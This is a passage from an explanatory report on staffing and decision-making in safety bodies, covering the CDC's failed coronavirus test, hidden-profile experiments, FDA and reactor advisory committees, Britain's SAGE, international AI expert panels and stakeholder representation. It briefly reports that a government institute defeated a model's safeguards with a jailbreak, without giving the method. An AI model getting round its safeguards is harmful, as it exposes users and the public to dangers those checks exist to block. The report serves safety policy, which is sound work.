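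Field investigators still need other professions. In July 1976 an unknown pneumonia broke out among people who had attended an American Legion convention in Philadelphia; 182 fell ill and 29 died. Officers interviewed survivors and linked the disease to the lobby of one hotel and the pavement outside, but they could not identify the cause, and for months neither could the CDC's laboratories. Around the new year Joseph McDade, a CDC microbiologist, re-examined his slides and found a bacterium that the standard tests had missed. The slides could not have shown where people were infected, so the investigation needed both the field officers and the microbiologist.

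### The failed coronavirus test and the 2022 review

In February 2020 the CDC had all these professions and still sent out a faulty test for the new coronavirus. The kit tested for three stretches of the virus's genetic code. Many state and local laboratories that tried it got positive signals from samples that contained no virus. Most state and local laboratories could not test patients until 26 February, when the CDC told them to leave out the component for the third stretch.

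CDC scientists reported in the journal *PLOS ONE* in December 2021 that the kit had two separate faults. One component had become contaminated with genetic material, probably while the CDC was making it. Another had a design fault that let its ingredients react with each other and produce a false signal. An internal review obtained by the broadcaster NPR had found that a final quality check suggested the kit could fail a third of the time, but the agency released it anyway.

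After researchers design a test, producing many identical kits is a manufacturing job. Manufacturers employ quality engineers to prevent contamination and stop bad batches from leaving the building. In 2023 the health department's inspector general blamed the failure of the CDC's test kits on weak internal controls. The agency needed people with manufacturing experience and the authority to hold the kits back. Adding more scientific professions would not have helped, since the CDC was already strong in molecular biology.

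In April 2022 Rochelle Walensky, then the CDC's director, asked James Macrae, an official from another federal health agency, to review how the CDC had handled the pandemic. He interviewed more than 100 people inside and outside the CDC. Presenting the results that August, Walensky said "our performance did not reliably meet expectations". The faults identified in the review were mainly in operations and communication: the CDC had released data too slowly, issued confusing guidance and moved staff in and out of the emergency response too quickly. Its promotion system also rewarded scientific papers more than practical results.

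The review relied on interviews, and an agency may find it easier to admit to poor communication than to poor science. The CDC also already had communication specialists, and in 2002 it had published a manual on communicating in emergencies. In February 2020 Nancy Messonnier, a senior CDC physician, warned that disruption to everyday life might be severe. The White House then took over most of the public briefings, which hiring more specialists would not have prevented.

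The last step of the argument for a mix of professions assumes that a body will act on what its professions know, and the CDC's experience is evidence against that. The NRC had the same difficulty in the 1980s when it let its specialists go. A safety body needs to employ a profession if nobody else has its knowledge, but the specialists also need enough authority to delay a decision.

### The case for hiring technical staff first

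In September 2023 Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce, the forerunner of the AI Security Institute, reported that "technical evaluations are critical" and that it was hiring technical AI experts "at start-up speed". Shannon Vallor, a philosopher, and Ewa Luger, who studies how people interact with data, quoted both statements critically in the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *A shrinking path to safety*.

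There is a good argument for the Taskforce's choice. A lawyer drafting a rule on models that could help make weapons needs to know what the models can do, and so does an economist estimating the rule's cost. If nobody in the government can test a model, both must rely on what the company tells them. People who can run these tests are rare and expensive, while a new body can consult a university sociologist for a few days when it needs one. If a body with ten posts filled each from a different profession, it might have too few technical staff to test anything.

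Some dangers also seem largely technical. Finding a jailbreak, as the British institute did with GPT-5.5, requires skill with models and an understanding of attacks. Supporters of technical hiring usually accept that a safety body also needs biologists and other specialists to judge the answers a jailbroken model gives. They disagree with their critics mainly about whether it needs social scientists, human-factors specialists and safety engineers.

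### The case for a wider mix from the start

Vallor and Luger argued that no technical expert is trained to say which harms are significant or whose values a model should follow. They compared AI with car safety, where engineers designed seat belts and crash-test dummies around the average male body and women suffered more deaths and injuries as a result. The comparison is useful, but it supports a narrower conclusion than they suggest. Engineers can crash-test a female dummy as easily as a male one, but nobody with influence over the tests asked them to. Non-technical professions therefore matter most when a safety body decides what to test.

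A philosopher or a sociologist can clarify what is at stake in a choice between safety and liberty, but has no more right than an engineer to make that choice for everyone else. Elected officials and the people who bear the risk have a better claim, so the role of values in safety decisions is a stronger reason to consult them than to change the staff.

A stronger argument comes from system safety, a branch of engineering that studies accidents in whole systems, including the people and organisations in them. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, argued that nobody can make an AI system safe through the design of the model alone. He treated whatever steers a process, whether a person or a program, as a controller that must meet four conditions:

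- It has a goal, which includes limits it must not cross.
- It can act on the process.
- It can observe the state of the process.
- It has an accurate model of how the process behaves.

Accidents often happen because the controller's model is wrong. In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a lorry crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver. As Dobbe recounts, the NTSB found that the car's software was not designed to recognise a lorry crossing its path, and that the design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods. A machine-learning engineer could have discovered the first fault by testing the software. The second involved what drivers believed about the car, which a human-factors specialist would have known how to study.

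The National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025) includes further examples from speakers at a June 2024 workshop. Tara Behrend, an organisational psychologist, described surgical students who knew that an AI training system was recording their mistakes. They were so afraid of making one that they behaved unnaturally, and the training worked less well. Cristina Banks, of the University of California, Berkeley, described a call centre that automated its easy calls to save time. Staff then handled one difficult call after another, and their stress rose. Testing the software alone would have revealed neither effect. These are single cases chosen by the speakers, so they show that such harms occur but not how common they are.

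Melissa Valentine of Stanford University, another speaker at the National Academies workshop, described a contrasting case in which a group of data scientists had less authority than the rest of their interdisciplinary team, and so had to compromise on methods of analysis they considered important. A safety body could make the opposite mistake to the NRC's and overrule the people who understand the model.

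### What divides the two sides

Much of the disagreement is about which harms matter most. If the main danger is a model that can help someone build a weapon, a safety body should first find out whether the model can do it. If the main danger is that hospitals or police forces will rely too much on ordinary models, testing the model alone misses most of the problem. A body responsible for both dangers needs staff who can test models and staff who can study how organisations use them.

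Some tests of AI models already depend on other professions. In 2025 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, several of them at the AI Security Institute, published experiments measuring how far conversations with AI models changed the political opinions of nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Measuring this capability required the methods of experimental psychology.

The two sides also disagree about whether other professions can be added later. The NRC added human factors after an accident, as a small unit in an agency of engineers, and ended the research within five years. This is some evidence for including other professions from the beginning, but it comes from only one agency, and an older programme might also have lost its funding in a period of spending cuts.

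A new body with few posts should probably give most of them to people who can test models, because it cannot easily borrow them. It should also hire at least one human-factors specialist and one safety engineer from the start, and give them a say in which tests to run. If they joined later, the body would already have built its tests and habits around the model alone.

The table below applies this reasoning to the main jobs of an AI safety body. "Evidence" means at least one documented case suggests that the profession's skills, or their absence, made a difference. Most of these cases come from other industries. "Judgement" means the choice seems sensible but has little direct support.

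| Job | Professions needed | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Testing whether safeguards hold | Machine-learning engineers and security specialists | Evidence: the British institute defeated GPT-5.5's safeguards |
| Deciding whether a model's answers are dangerous | Biologists, chemists and other specialists in the hazard | Judgement |
| Studying how people respond to a model's errors | Human-factors specialists and experimental psychologists | Evidence: Three Mile Island, the 737 MAX and the Tesla crash |
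| Auditing a company's records and conduct | Auditors trained to detect false records and interview staff | Evidence: factory audits, though nobody assigned the teams at random |
| Assessing a company's management | Organisational researchers and safety engineers | Judgement |
| Writing rules and granting licences | Lawyers, economists and safety engineers | Judgement |
| Investigating incidents | Engineers and human-factors specialists | Evidence: the inquiries into Three Mile Island |
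| Tracking harm across a population | Epidemiologists, statisticians and social scientists | Evidence for epidemiologists in outbreaks of disease; judgement for AI |
| Producing tests for others to use | Quality engineers and operations managers | Evidence: the CDC's failed coronavirus test |
| Warning and advising the public | Communication specialists | Evidence: the CDC's 2022 review, which relied on interviews |

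## How groups of mixed experts reach a decision

A safety body that has hired experts from several professions still has to combine what they know into one decision, and a group can easily overlook a fact that only one member knows. Psychologists use the term "hidden profile" for a situation in which the members together have enough information to choose the best option, but each member's share of it favours a worse one.

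### An example with three experts

Suppose a company asks three experts whether it should release an AI model. All three know the same three reasons to release it: the model does well on standard tests, its safeguards resisted the usual attacks, and it would help hospitals. Each expert also knows two reasons to hold it back.

| Expert | Reasons to hold that only this expert knows | Balance this expert sees |
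|---|---|---|
| Security engineer | An unusual attack works; the company's logs would not record it | 3 to 2 for release |
| Biologist | The model corrected an error in a dangerous procedure; the standard tests leave that procedure out | 3 to 2 for release |
| Psychologist | Users stop checking the answers after a week; they ignore the warning message | 3 to 2 for release |
| All three together | All six | 6 to 3 for holding |

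If the reasons carry equal weight, the group should hold the model back. But a vote before any discussion would be unanimous for release.

Discussion can correct the mistake only if enough of the six reasons come up. Let *p* be the chance that an expert mentions a given reason they know. A reason known to only one expert comes up with probability *p*. A reason known to all three comes up unless all of them leave it out, so its probability is 1 − (1 − *p*)³. If *p* is 25%, a reason known to one expert has a 25% chance of coming up, and a reason known to all three has a chance of about 58%.

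Each expert starts with two reasons to hold and hears, on average, 4*p* more from the other two. The balance changes for a typical expert when

2 + 4*p* > 3, or *p* > 1/4.

If *p* is only 20%, the typical expert finishes with 2.8 reasons to hold the model and three to release it, so the group will probably release it. Experts who already favour release may also mention fewer reasons against it, which lowers *p* for the reasons the group needs to hear. Adding people with the same shared knowledge makes the imbalance worse. With eight experts and *p* at 25%, a reason they all know comes up 90% of the time.

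### Experiments on hidden profiles

In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) tested this on students at Miami University in Ohio. Groups of four chose the best of three imaginary candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points, four bad and four neutral, while B and C each had four good, four bad and eight neutral.

In 18 groups every student read everything, and 83% of these groups chose A. In the other 38 groups each student read all four of A's bad points but only two of the good ones, a different two for each student. Only 18% of these groups chose A, although the four students could have pieced together the full description and the researchers had warned them that others might have different facts.

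Discussion often strengthened the original mistake. In the groups whose information mostly favoured B, 61% of the students preferred B before they talked and 75% did afterwards. They also remembered more of the winner's good points than before. Disagreement within a group did not help. Of the groups split evenly between B and C, 12% chose A, compared with 24% of the groups that leaned towards B. Stasser and Titus had expected the split groups to do better, because disagreement should lead people to look harder at the evidence.

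Lu, Yuan and McLeod's 2012 meta-analysis of 65 such studies found that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had the full information, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. *'I've Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!'* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) reports a correlation of 0.56 between how much of the unshared information a group pooled and the quality of its decision, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect positive one. The share of discussion time spent on unshared information mattered less, with a correlation of 0.25. A chairman should therefore care more about getting each fact mentioned once than about how long the group discusses it.

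Researchers disagree about why groups fail. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes (2008), in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, attribute failure mostly to faulty memory and the structure of the task, rather than to how people choose what to share. Stasser and Titus had taken back the candidate descriptions before the discussion, so their students argued from memory. Experts who bring their papers to a meeting should have less trouble remembering the facts. But written notes would not stop people from judging new facts in the light of a preference they already hold. Faulmüller and colleagues calculated in 2010 that, because of this tendency, almost half of groups would fail even if every fact came out.

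Unlike members of a safety committee, the students also talked only once, had little at stake and chose among options whose merits the researchers had fixed in advance. Real experts can ask for more data and meet again. Their professional reputations and employers may also make them slower to change their minds in public. Although the eightfold difference is good evidence that the problem exists, it is therefore a poor estimate of how large the problem would be in a real committee.

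### Mixed teams at work

On average, mixed teams barely outperform uniform ones, which suggests that they don't routinely pool what they know. Joshi and Roh (2009), in *The Role of Context in Work Team Diversity Research*, combined 39 studies of 8,757 workplace teams and found a correlation of about 0.04 between performance and diversity in education, job function or length of service.

A much larger analysis, *The relationship between team diversity and team performance* (Wallrich, Opara and colleagues, 2024), had almost the same findings. It gathered 2,638 results from 615 reports in 13 languages. Differences in job function and length of service had a correlation of 0.042 with performance, so they account for less than 0.2% of the variation in performance (0.042 squared). The correlation was 0.020 for differences in education, values, personality and intelligence, and 0.014 for differences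 such as age, sex and nationality. Wallrich and colleagues had decided beforehand to treat any correlation below 0.1 as too small to matter.

Unlike the hidden-profile experiments, this analysis left out most student groups. However, 43% of its data came from top management teams, which were often judged by their company's results, and those depend on much besides the quality of discussion. Members were also not randomly assigned. The correlations for job-related diversity varied widely around the average, mostly from −0.15 to 0.23. Results were slightly better for complex tasks than for simple ones.

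These results are consistent with the case for hiring several professions. A team of accountants and salespeople may gain little from its mix because its task needs only one of the two professions, but a team assessing a reactor without a metallurgist may miss a crack. *Composition considerations for fluid teams*, a review of temporary teams, concludes that mixed backgrounds should help when the task needs a mix, the backgrounds are relevant to the task and the team can draw on them. The hidden-profile experiments suggest that the last condition is the hardest to meet.

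### The reactor safeguards committee

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards is an example of a long-lived expert committee. Congress gave it a statutory basis in 1957. The NRC appoints its members, at most 15, for four-year terms. They have mainly been engineers and scientists from universities, national laboratories and power companies, with specialities such as reactor fuel, materials and risk analysis. The law does not require the committee to include any particular profession.

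The committee holds most of its meetings in public, questions both the company and the NRC's staff, and sends the commissioners a letter with its conclusions. Members who disagree can attach their own comments. The NRC does not have to follow the advice, but it must make the committee's report on a licence application public.

In 2020, while reviewing NuScale's small reactor, the committee warned of a problem with the boron dissolved in the cooling water to slow the nuclear reaction. After some accidents, water with too little boron could collect outside the core, then flow back in and raise the power again. NuScale changed the design, and the committee then supported its certification. The members' specialised knowledge mattered, but so did a procedure that let them keep asking questions for months.

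Trump's May 2025 order cut the committee's personnel and functions to the legal minimum and directed it to concentrate on issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy" (White House, 2025). The NRC interprets the minimum as reviewing new reactors and proposed safety standards (NRC, *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*). The commissioners may refer other work to the committee, so it appears to be up to them whether it still reviews renewals of existing licences, as it used to.

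Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the nuclear industry's safety record, told Government Executive (2025) that the committee had added members with expertise in new reactor technologies and would have to cut some of its members. The law sets a maximum size but no minimum, so the NRC has to decide how many members the work requires. If it cuts by seniority or convenience, it may lose the only member who understands a particular coolant or fuel.

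There is a reasonable argument for sparing scarce experts from routine reviews, but a review that looks routine at first may not stay routine, as happened with MCAS. The committee should at least be able to choose some cases itself, so that it does not depend entirely on others to notice what is new.

### Votes on new drugs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also takes outside advice, but its drug committees usually vote. A typical panel includes physicians, a statistician and a consumer representative, and sometimes a patient. An industry representative may take part but not vote. The members read briefing documents from the FDA and the company, hear both sides in public, and answer questions such as whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks.

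Daval, Kesselheim and colleagues studied the FDA's drug advisory committees from 2010 to 2021 in *JAMA Health Forum*. The FDA's decisions matched 88% of the votes they examined. This agreement does not prove that the advice changed anything, because the committee reads the FDA's own analysis before voting and may simply be agreeing with it. The unfavourable votes are more informative. The FDA approved 97% of new drugs after a favourable vote but refused only 67% after an unfavourable one.

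Aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, was the best-known case. In November 2020 the committee voted on whether one positive trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked, given that a second trial had failed. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes. The FDA approved the drug in June 2021 based on its effect on a protein in the brain, a basis the committee had not voted on. Three members resigned. One of them, Kesselheim, later co-wrote the study of voting, so he had a personal stake in its subject. The maker stopped selling the drug in 2024.

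Conflicts of interest seem to affect votes in some circumstances. Genevieve Kanter analysed the votes of nearly 1,400 members of FDA drug committees between 1997 and 2011. Members with financial ties only to the company seeking approval voted in its favour about 63% of the time, compared with 52% for members in general. Among those who sat on that company's advisory board, the figure was 84%. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors showed no such bias. These are associations, and the ties may not have caused the votes, since a company may recruit advisers who already believe in its approach.

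The effect on final outcomes may be smaller. Peter Lurie and colleagues examined 221 FDA committee meetings held from 2001 to 2004 and found that excluding every member with a conflict would not have reversed the majority at any of them. But their method removed only those members' votes, so it could not detect how they might have influenced colleagues during the discussion.

In 2007 the FDA replaced voting in turn with simultaneous voting. When members vote in turn, later voters can follow earlier ones instead of their own judgement. Simultaneous voting prevents this, but members can still follow the views that others often reveal in the discussion beforehand.

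### Scientific advice on Covid-19 in Britain

Britain's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) normally gave the government a single agreed view. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, and Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, co-chaired it during the pandemic. It had no fixed membership, and they invited different people to each meeting and drew on specialist groups for modelling, behaviour and respiratory viruses.

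The government at first kept the names secret, but in April 2020 *The Guardian* obtained a list of 23 attendees. Anthony Costello, a former director at the World Health Organization, counted seven modellers, seven clinical academics and two behavioural scientists among them, and criticised the lack of people who had run local public health services. Such people might have known how many contacts a health department could trace, which a model of infections would not show. Economists at the Treasury advised ministers separately, so no single group weighed the likely course of the epidemic against the economic effects of each policy.

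The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by Heather Hallett, a former judge, published its first report in July 2024. It covered Britain's preparations before 2020, which were mainly for influenza. Hallett concluded that advisers had too little freedom to dissent, that few outsiders challenged them and that "groupthink" often undermined their advice. She also found that ministers heard too narrow a range of scientific opinion.

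Her second main report, in November 2025, dealt with decisions during the pandemic. Hallett praised SAGE for producing high-quality advice at great speed and directed much of her criticism at ministers, who had not told the scientists clearly what they wanted to achieve. She also found that "behavioural fatigue", the idea that people would soon tire of restrictions, had no basis in behavioural science. SAGE had a group of behavioural scientists, but the government failed to check the idea with them. To widen the range of advice, she recommended recruiting SAGE's experts openly and including the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

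In groupthink, people suppress their doubts to preserve agreement. In a hidden profile, people may be willing to disagree but have no doubts, because each has seen only part of the evidence. An inquiry has difficulty telling the two apart afterwards, since both leave a record of easy consensus. The distinction affects the choice of remedy, because permission to dissent helps someone who is suppressing a doubt but does little for someone who doesn't know that a colleague holds the missing fact.

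### Asking for facts before opinions

The most direct way to deal with a hidden profile is to ask members for evidence before they announce a preference. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt tested this in 2010. Nicholson and colleagues report that 40% of the groups told to exchange facts first found the best option, compared with 7% of the groups that began with their preferences. Most groups therefore missed the best option even when they exchanged facts first.

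It also helps if everyone knows who is expert in what. Nicholson and colleagues list this, along with making a group rank every option, among the few measures that have improved both the exchange of information and the final decision. A chairman can easily make this known by introducing each member's speciality and asking them, "What do you know about this that the rest of us probably don't?"

Familiarity may also help. *Group composition and decision making*, by Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale, describes an experiment in which groups tried to solve a fictional crime. Groups of strangers did best when everyone had all the clues, but groups that included people who knew each other did best when important clues were not shared with everyone. Members of a panel that meets once for a day have little chance to build this familiarity.

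### Independent written estimates

Experts can also each write down a judgement before hearing the others. In the Delphi method, developed at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. Rowe and Wright reviewed experiments on the method in 1999 and found that Delphi groups were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, less accurate in one and equally accurate in two. The number of studies is small, and many used students answering questions outside their expertise.

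Similarly, several universities in the modelling group that advised SAGE estimated the spread of the virus with their own models, and the group then combined the results. Separate estimates are especially useful when the answer is a number, because averaging them partly cancels out errors in different directions.

Written verdicts can do harm when there is a hidden profile, though. The three experts in the example would each write "release", and seeing that they agreed would make them more confident. In another experiment by Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, participants read invented preferences attributed to their fellow group members. Only 28% of them found the best option, compared with 61% of those who saw no preferences. The experts should therefore write down and circulate their evidence without verdicts, and give their judgements only after reading the whole list.

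### Assigned opponents

Hallett recommended in her first report that the civil service use "red teams", people from outside a group who are assigned to challenge its evidence and advice. Experiments on similar methods have had mixed results. In *Information sampling and group decision making*, Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues compared free discussion with discussion in which each member had to argue for a different option. Members assigned an option brought up more information, both what everyone already knew and what only some knew, but Nicholson and colleagues note that the decisions were no better.

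Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013), in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, had more success with a devil's advocate, who attacks the group's favoured option. Groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups in free discussion, but also had more personal conflict, which could make a decision harder to carry out. Waddell and colleagues cautioned that the benefit might shrink if the hidden profile were stronger.

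People who really disagree have an advantage over people assigned to disagree because they usually have evidence for their view. When Brodbeck, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2002) put people with different preferences in the same group, the group used more of its unshared information. Decisions improved most when every member began with a different preference. This seems to conflict with Stasser and Titus's finding that splitting a group between two inferior candidates did not help. One difference is that if every member prefers a different option, someone must initially favour the best one.

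An assigned opponent also needs access to the specialists' evidence. In the three-expert example, a red team could argue well against release and still not learn about the missing logs unless it questioned the security engineer.

A less confrontational method is to imagine failure. Nicholson and colleagues asked groups making a hiring decision to suppose that their choice had gone badly wrong and explain why. The exercise improved their use of information and their decisions. A safety panel could easily do the same before approving a release, although the evidence is early and comes from one kind of task.

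### Minority opinions and dissent channels

Publishing a minority opinion shows officials and the public that the experts disagreed and why. It also spares dissenters from having to sign a conclusion they reject. There is little evidence that it improves the group's decision. In the nearest experiment, Stewart, Billings and Stasser (1998) made groups accountable to an outside audience, which Nicholson and colleagues list among the measures that improved neither the exchange of information nor the decision. Naming dissenters may also expose them to attack. Still, the additional comments in the reactor committee's letters give the commissioners the dissenter's reasons, which a vote count leaves out.

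An NRC employee who disagrees with an established agency position can formally dissent by filing a "differing professional opinion". A small panel, with one member drawn from names the employee suggests, examines the objection. A senior manager then decides, and the employee can appeal.

Joram Hopenfeld, an NRC engineer, used the process in the early 1990s to object to rules that let plants keep running with cracked steam generator tubes. These tubes separate radioactive water from the steam that drives the turbine. His objection stayed open, but it took about a decade to get a thorough answer, after the NRC asked the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to act as the panel. In 2001 the committee found that several of his concerns had merit, and the NRC added work on them to its research plans.

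Other objections fail, such as the one Michael Peck, a former resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, made in 2013. He argued that the plant should shut down until its owner proved it could withstand earthquakes on newly studied faults. A review panel disagreed, and he lost his appeal in 2014. Some dissenters are wrong, so a dissent channel can work well even when an objection fails. Better tests of the channel are whether independent people examined the evidence, how long they took, and whether the employee's career suffered.

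Dissent channels work only for people who already know something is wrong. They would have suited the Boeing representative who worried in 2016 about repeated MCAS activation, but they would not help the three experts who each sincerely favour release. Asking for facts first is the remedy with the strongest experimental support for the experts' problem, and it is also one of the easiest to use.

### Expert panels on AI

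Governments have set up three large groups of experts to advise them on AI. Their tasks differ, and so do the remedies they need.

| Group | How members are chosen | Size and fields | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU scientific panel of independent experts | The European Commission selects them; they must be independent of AI providers | Up to 60; the Commission's 2025 call sought expertise in areas such as model evaluation, risk assessment and cybersecurity | Advice to the EU AI Office, and alerts about dangerous models |
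| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | The General Assembly appoints them on the secretary-general's recommendation | 40; no more than two from one country or institution; the members appointed in February 2026 include AI researchers and the journalist Maria Ressa | A yearly summary of evidence, without policy recommendations |
| International AI Safety Report | Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, chairs it; governments and international bodies nominate an advisory panel | More than 100 experts contributed to the February 2026 edition; the report lists their institutions, not their professions | A review of what AI can do, its risks and possible safeguards, without policy recommendations |

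The EU panel comes closest to making a safety decision. If it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert", which may lead the Commission to investigate or act against the company. It can also ask the Commission to demand information from a developer. The Commission's call lists mostly technical fields, so the panel may have few members who know how hospitals or police forces use a model.

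A decision on whether to issue an alert could easily become a hidden profile, because a few members might know of separate weaknesses in a model while all 60 have read the developer's reassuring test results. Before the discussion, the panel's secretariat could ask every member for relevant evidence, circulate one list without names or verdicts, and mark the items that came from only one person. A smaller group with the relevant specialities could then question those members and draft the alert. The full panel could vote simultaneously and send any minority opinion to the AI Office with the result. Confidentiality complicates this, because a member who has seen a company's secrets may not be free to share them.

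The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report review evidence instead of deciding on a particular model. Contributors work in writing over months, which reduces their reliance on memory, but they can still agree on wording so general that it conceals a dispute. The first International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, avoided this on the question of whether humans could lose control of AI. It reported that some experts thought this implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. A minister could learn more from that range than from an average, and more still if the report also gave each group's main reasons and professions.

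## Seats for workers, patients and the public

Governments chose the members of their AI panels mostly for their expertise. Safety bodies in other fields also give seats to stakeholders, meaning people or groups who bear the risks or burdens of a decision, such as workers in a plant, its neighbours, or patients who take a drug. Companies bear burdens too, but they seldom have trouble being heard.

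There are four main reasons for including stakeholders. Suppose a regulator must decide whether hospitals may let an AI model choose which patients a nurse sees first:

- Nurses know things the developers do not, such as how staff work around a slow computer on a busy night.
- Patients bear the risk, which gives them a claim to be heard even if they have nothing new to tell the experts.
- People may accept the decision more readily if someone like them took part in it.
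- A patients' group can watch whether the regulator has started to favour the company.

These reasons often call for different participants. A regulator that wants knowledge should look for experienced nurses, regardless of whom they represent. If patients are included because they bear the risk, they should choose their own representative. People who watch for regulatory capture need access to documents, time and a willingness to be unpopular, and if they publish an awkward discovery, they will make the decision harder to accept. A regulator that only wants its decisions accepted has little reason to give participants any influence.

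Stakeholders' powers also vary. When a regulator consults stakeholders, it hears their views and then decides alone. A vote gives them a share in the decision, although one vote in fifteen rarely changes the result. A group with its own money and staff can check what the experts tell it. Ian Ayres, an American law professor, and John Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist, describe a group that was short of both (*Tripartism*, 1991). In the early 1980s, when one of them worked there, the Australian Federation of Consumer Organisations could fill only about 50 seats at a time on the committees that wrote product standards. It sometimes declined a seat but asked for drafts and minutes so it could step in later.

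### A third party at the table

Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) began *Responsive Regulation* with a dilemma. An inspector who deals with the same company for years can learn to cooperate with it, which saves both sides money, but this familiarity also makes capture and bribery easier. Rotating inspectors or binding them to narrow rules reduces that danger but loses much of the cooperation.

They proposed to keep the cooperation and add a public-interest group to watch it, an arrangement they called tripartism. The group would have three rights:

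1. It could see all the information that the regulator sees.
2. It would have a seat when the regulator and the company negotiate.
3. It could sue or prosecute the company under the same law as the regulator.

In a factory, for example, a union's safety representative would accompany the government inspector, attend the meeting at the end of the visit and receive the report. If the inspector failed to act on a dangerous machine, the representative could pursue the case. A group in this role need not be selfless. Ayres and Braithwaite suggested, for instance, that car rental firms might be good guardians of car quality.

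A small model shows why the extra party might help. Suppose that when a company cheats and the agency ignores it, the company gains 4 points and the public gains 1. If the agency punishes the cheating, each gains 2. Let α, between 0 and 1, be the weight that the agency gives to the company's interests. The agency will ignore the cheating if

4α + 1(1 − α) > 2, or α > 1/3.

The company can raise the agency's α by lobbying. If raising it above one third costs $2 million and cheating is worth $5 million, the company will pay. If two other groups can also take the company to court, it must win over all three, because any one of them can act alone. At $2 million each, that costs $6 million, which is more than cheating is worth.

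A company can capture the groups too. Ayres and Braithwaite answered this objection by arguing that members who learn of a bad deal can replace their leaders or start a rival group, and that some activists would refuse any offer. The first safeguard depends on members finding out. The model also assumes that a group costs as much to win over as the agency. If a small charity would soften its position for a $500,000 grant, the total cost of winning over both falls to $3 million and cheating becomes profitable again. The simplest version of tripartism has only one group, which the state may choose, so a captured government could pick one friendly to the company. *Tripartism* mentions a proposal to give every citizen a voucher for the group of their choice and to give seats to the groups that collect the most.

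Groups can also be too hostile. A union leader may win more votes by losing a dramatic fight than by quietly negotiating a safer machine. Ayres and Braithwaite report that the political scientist John Scholz compared 34 American states in 1991 and found that enforcement prevented fewer injuries where workers were more involved. But he measured involvement by complaints per worker, which may rise because enforcement is poor. Ayres and Braithwaite thought exclusion makes groups extreme, since people who expect to be shut out next time will take whatever they can get now.

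That is plausible, but they called their own case "purely theoretical". *Self-interest and responsive regulation* objects that they underrated the many subtle ways interest groups exert influence. *Empowering Stakeholders*, a law review article, concludes that such collaboration needs local issues, groups willing to cooperate, and a mainstream able to exclude fringe groups. The last condition is uncomfortable because somebody has to decide which groups are fringe, and in the late 1980s many officials would have included AIDS activists.

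### AIDS activists and drug trials

AZT was the first drug approved in the United States for AIDS. In 1986, researchers ended its main trial of 282 patients ahead of schedule, after 19 patients taking a placebo had died but only one taking AZT had. The FDA approved the drug in March 1987. That month, activists in New York founded ACT UP, which demanded faster access to other drugs, and in October 1988 about a thousand protesters surrounded the FDA's headquarters.

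*The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein, 1995) examines how AIDS activists, whose protests had won attention but not scientists' trust in their judgement, became credible. They learned enough of the language of virology and statistics to criticise a trial's design. They spoke for the patients whom researchers needed as volunteers. They combined moral and scientific arguments, saying for instance that a trial without women was unfair and gave doctors little information about treating women. They also took sides in an existing dispute between experts who wanted trials with very similar patients and strict rules and experts who wanted trials that resembled ordinary medical practice.

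They also knew, unlike many researchers, how participants got around trial rules. Some had chemists test their capsules to see whether they were getting the placebo, or shared pills with each other. Others secretly took forbidden medicines. A strict trial could therefore produce worse data than a flexible one, because desperate people broke its rules and lied about it.

In 1989 officials began letting patients who could not join a trial of the drug ddI get it outside the trial. In 1992 the FDA adopted accelerated approval, which lets it approve a drug for a serious illness on an indirect sign of benefit, such as a higher immune cell count, and require proof later. Activists also gained voting seats on committees of the government's AIDS trial network. According to *AIDS and Objectivity*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of Epstein's book on the subject, the conflicts fundamentally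 transformed how the FDA operates. However, the activists had powerful allies, since drug companies and the White House also wanted quicker approvals.

Some AIDS activists later doubted whether drugs should be approved quickly on indirect signs of benefit. In 1993 Concorde, a mainly British and French trial with more than 1,700 participants, found that taking AZT before symptoms appeared raised immune-cell counts but did not prolong life, so the counts had been a misleading sign. In 1994 the Treatment Action Group, whose founders had left ACT UP, urged the FDA to require a larger trial before it approved saquinavir, the first of a new class of drugs. *Impure Science* (Epstein, 1996) recounts that other AIDS groups were furious. The FDA approved saquinavir in December 1995, and combinations including drugs of this class soon cut deaths dramatically. In hindsight, fast approval looks right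 for those drugs but worse for aducanumab, the Alzheimer's drug that the FDA approved by the same route in 2021.

The case is good evidence that patients can improve expert decisions. But people who bear the same risk may disagree about how much of it to accept, so one representative cannot speak for all of them. The leading treatment activists were mostly white, well-educated gay men, while the epidemic was also spreading among drug users and poor women. As the activists became experts, they had less in common with many of the patients they represented.

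### The citizens' council in Prince William Sound

On 24 March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* hit a reef in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil. For years local fishermen had asked for better tugboat escorts for tankers. They had no formal way to pursue the request, and nobody adopted their recommendations, according to *Chronology of Prevention and Response Tugs in Prince William Sound* (2006). The chronology is by the Prince William Sound Regional Citizens' Advisory Council, which local people began to organise in July 1989.

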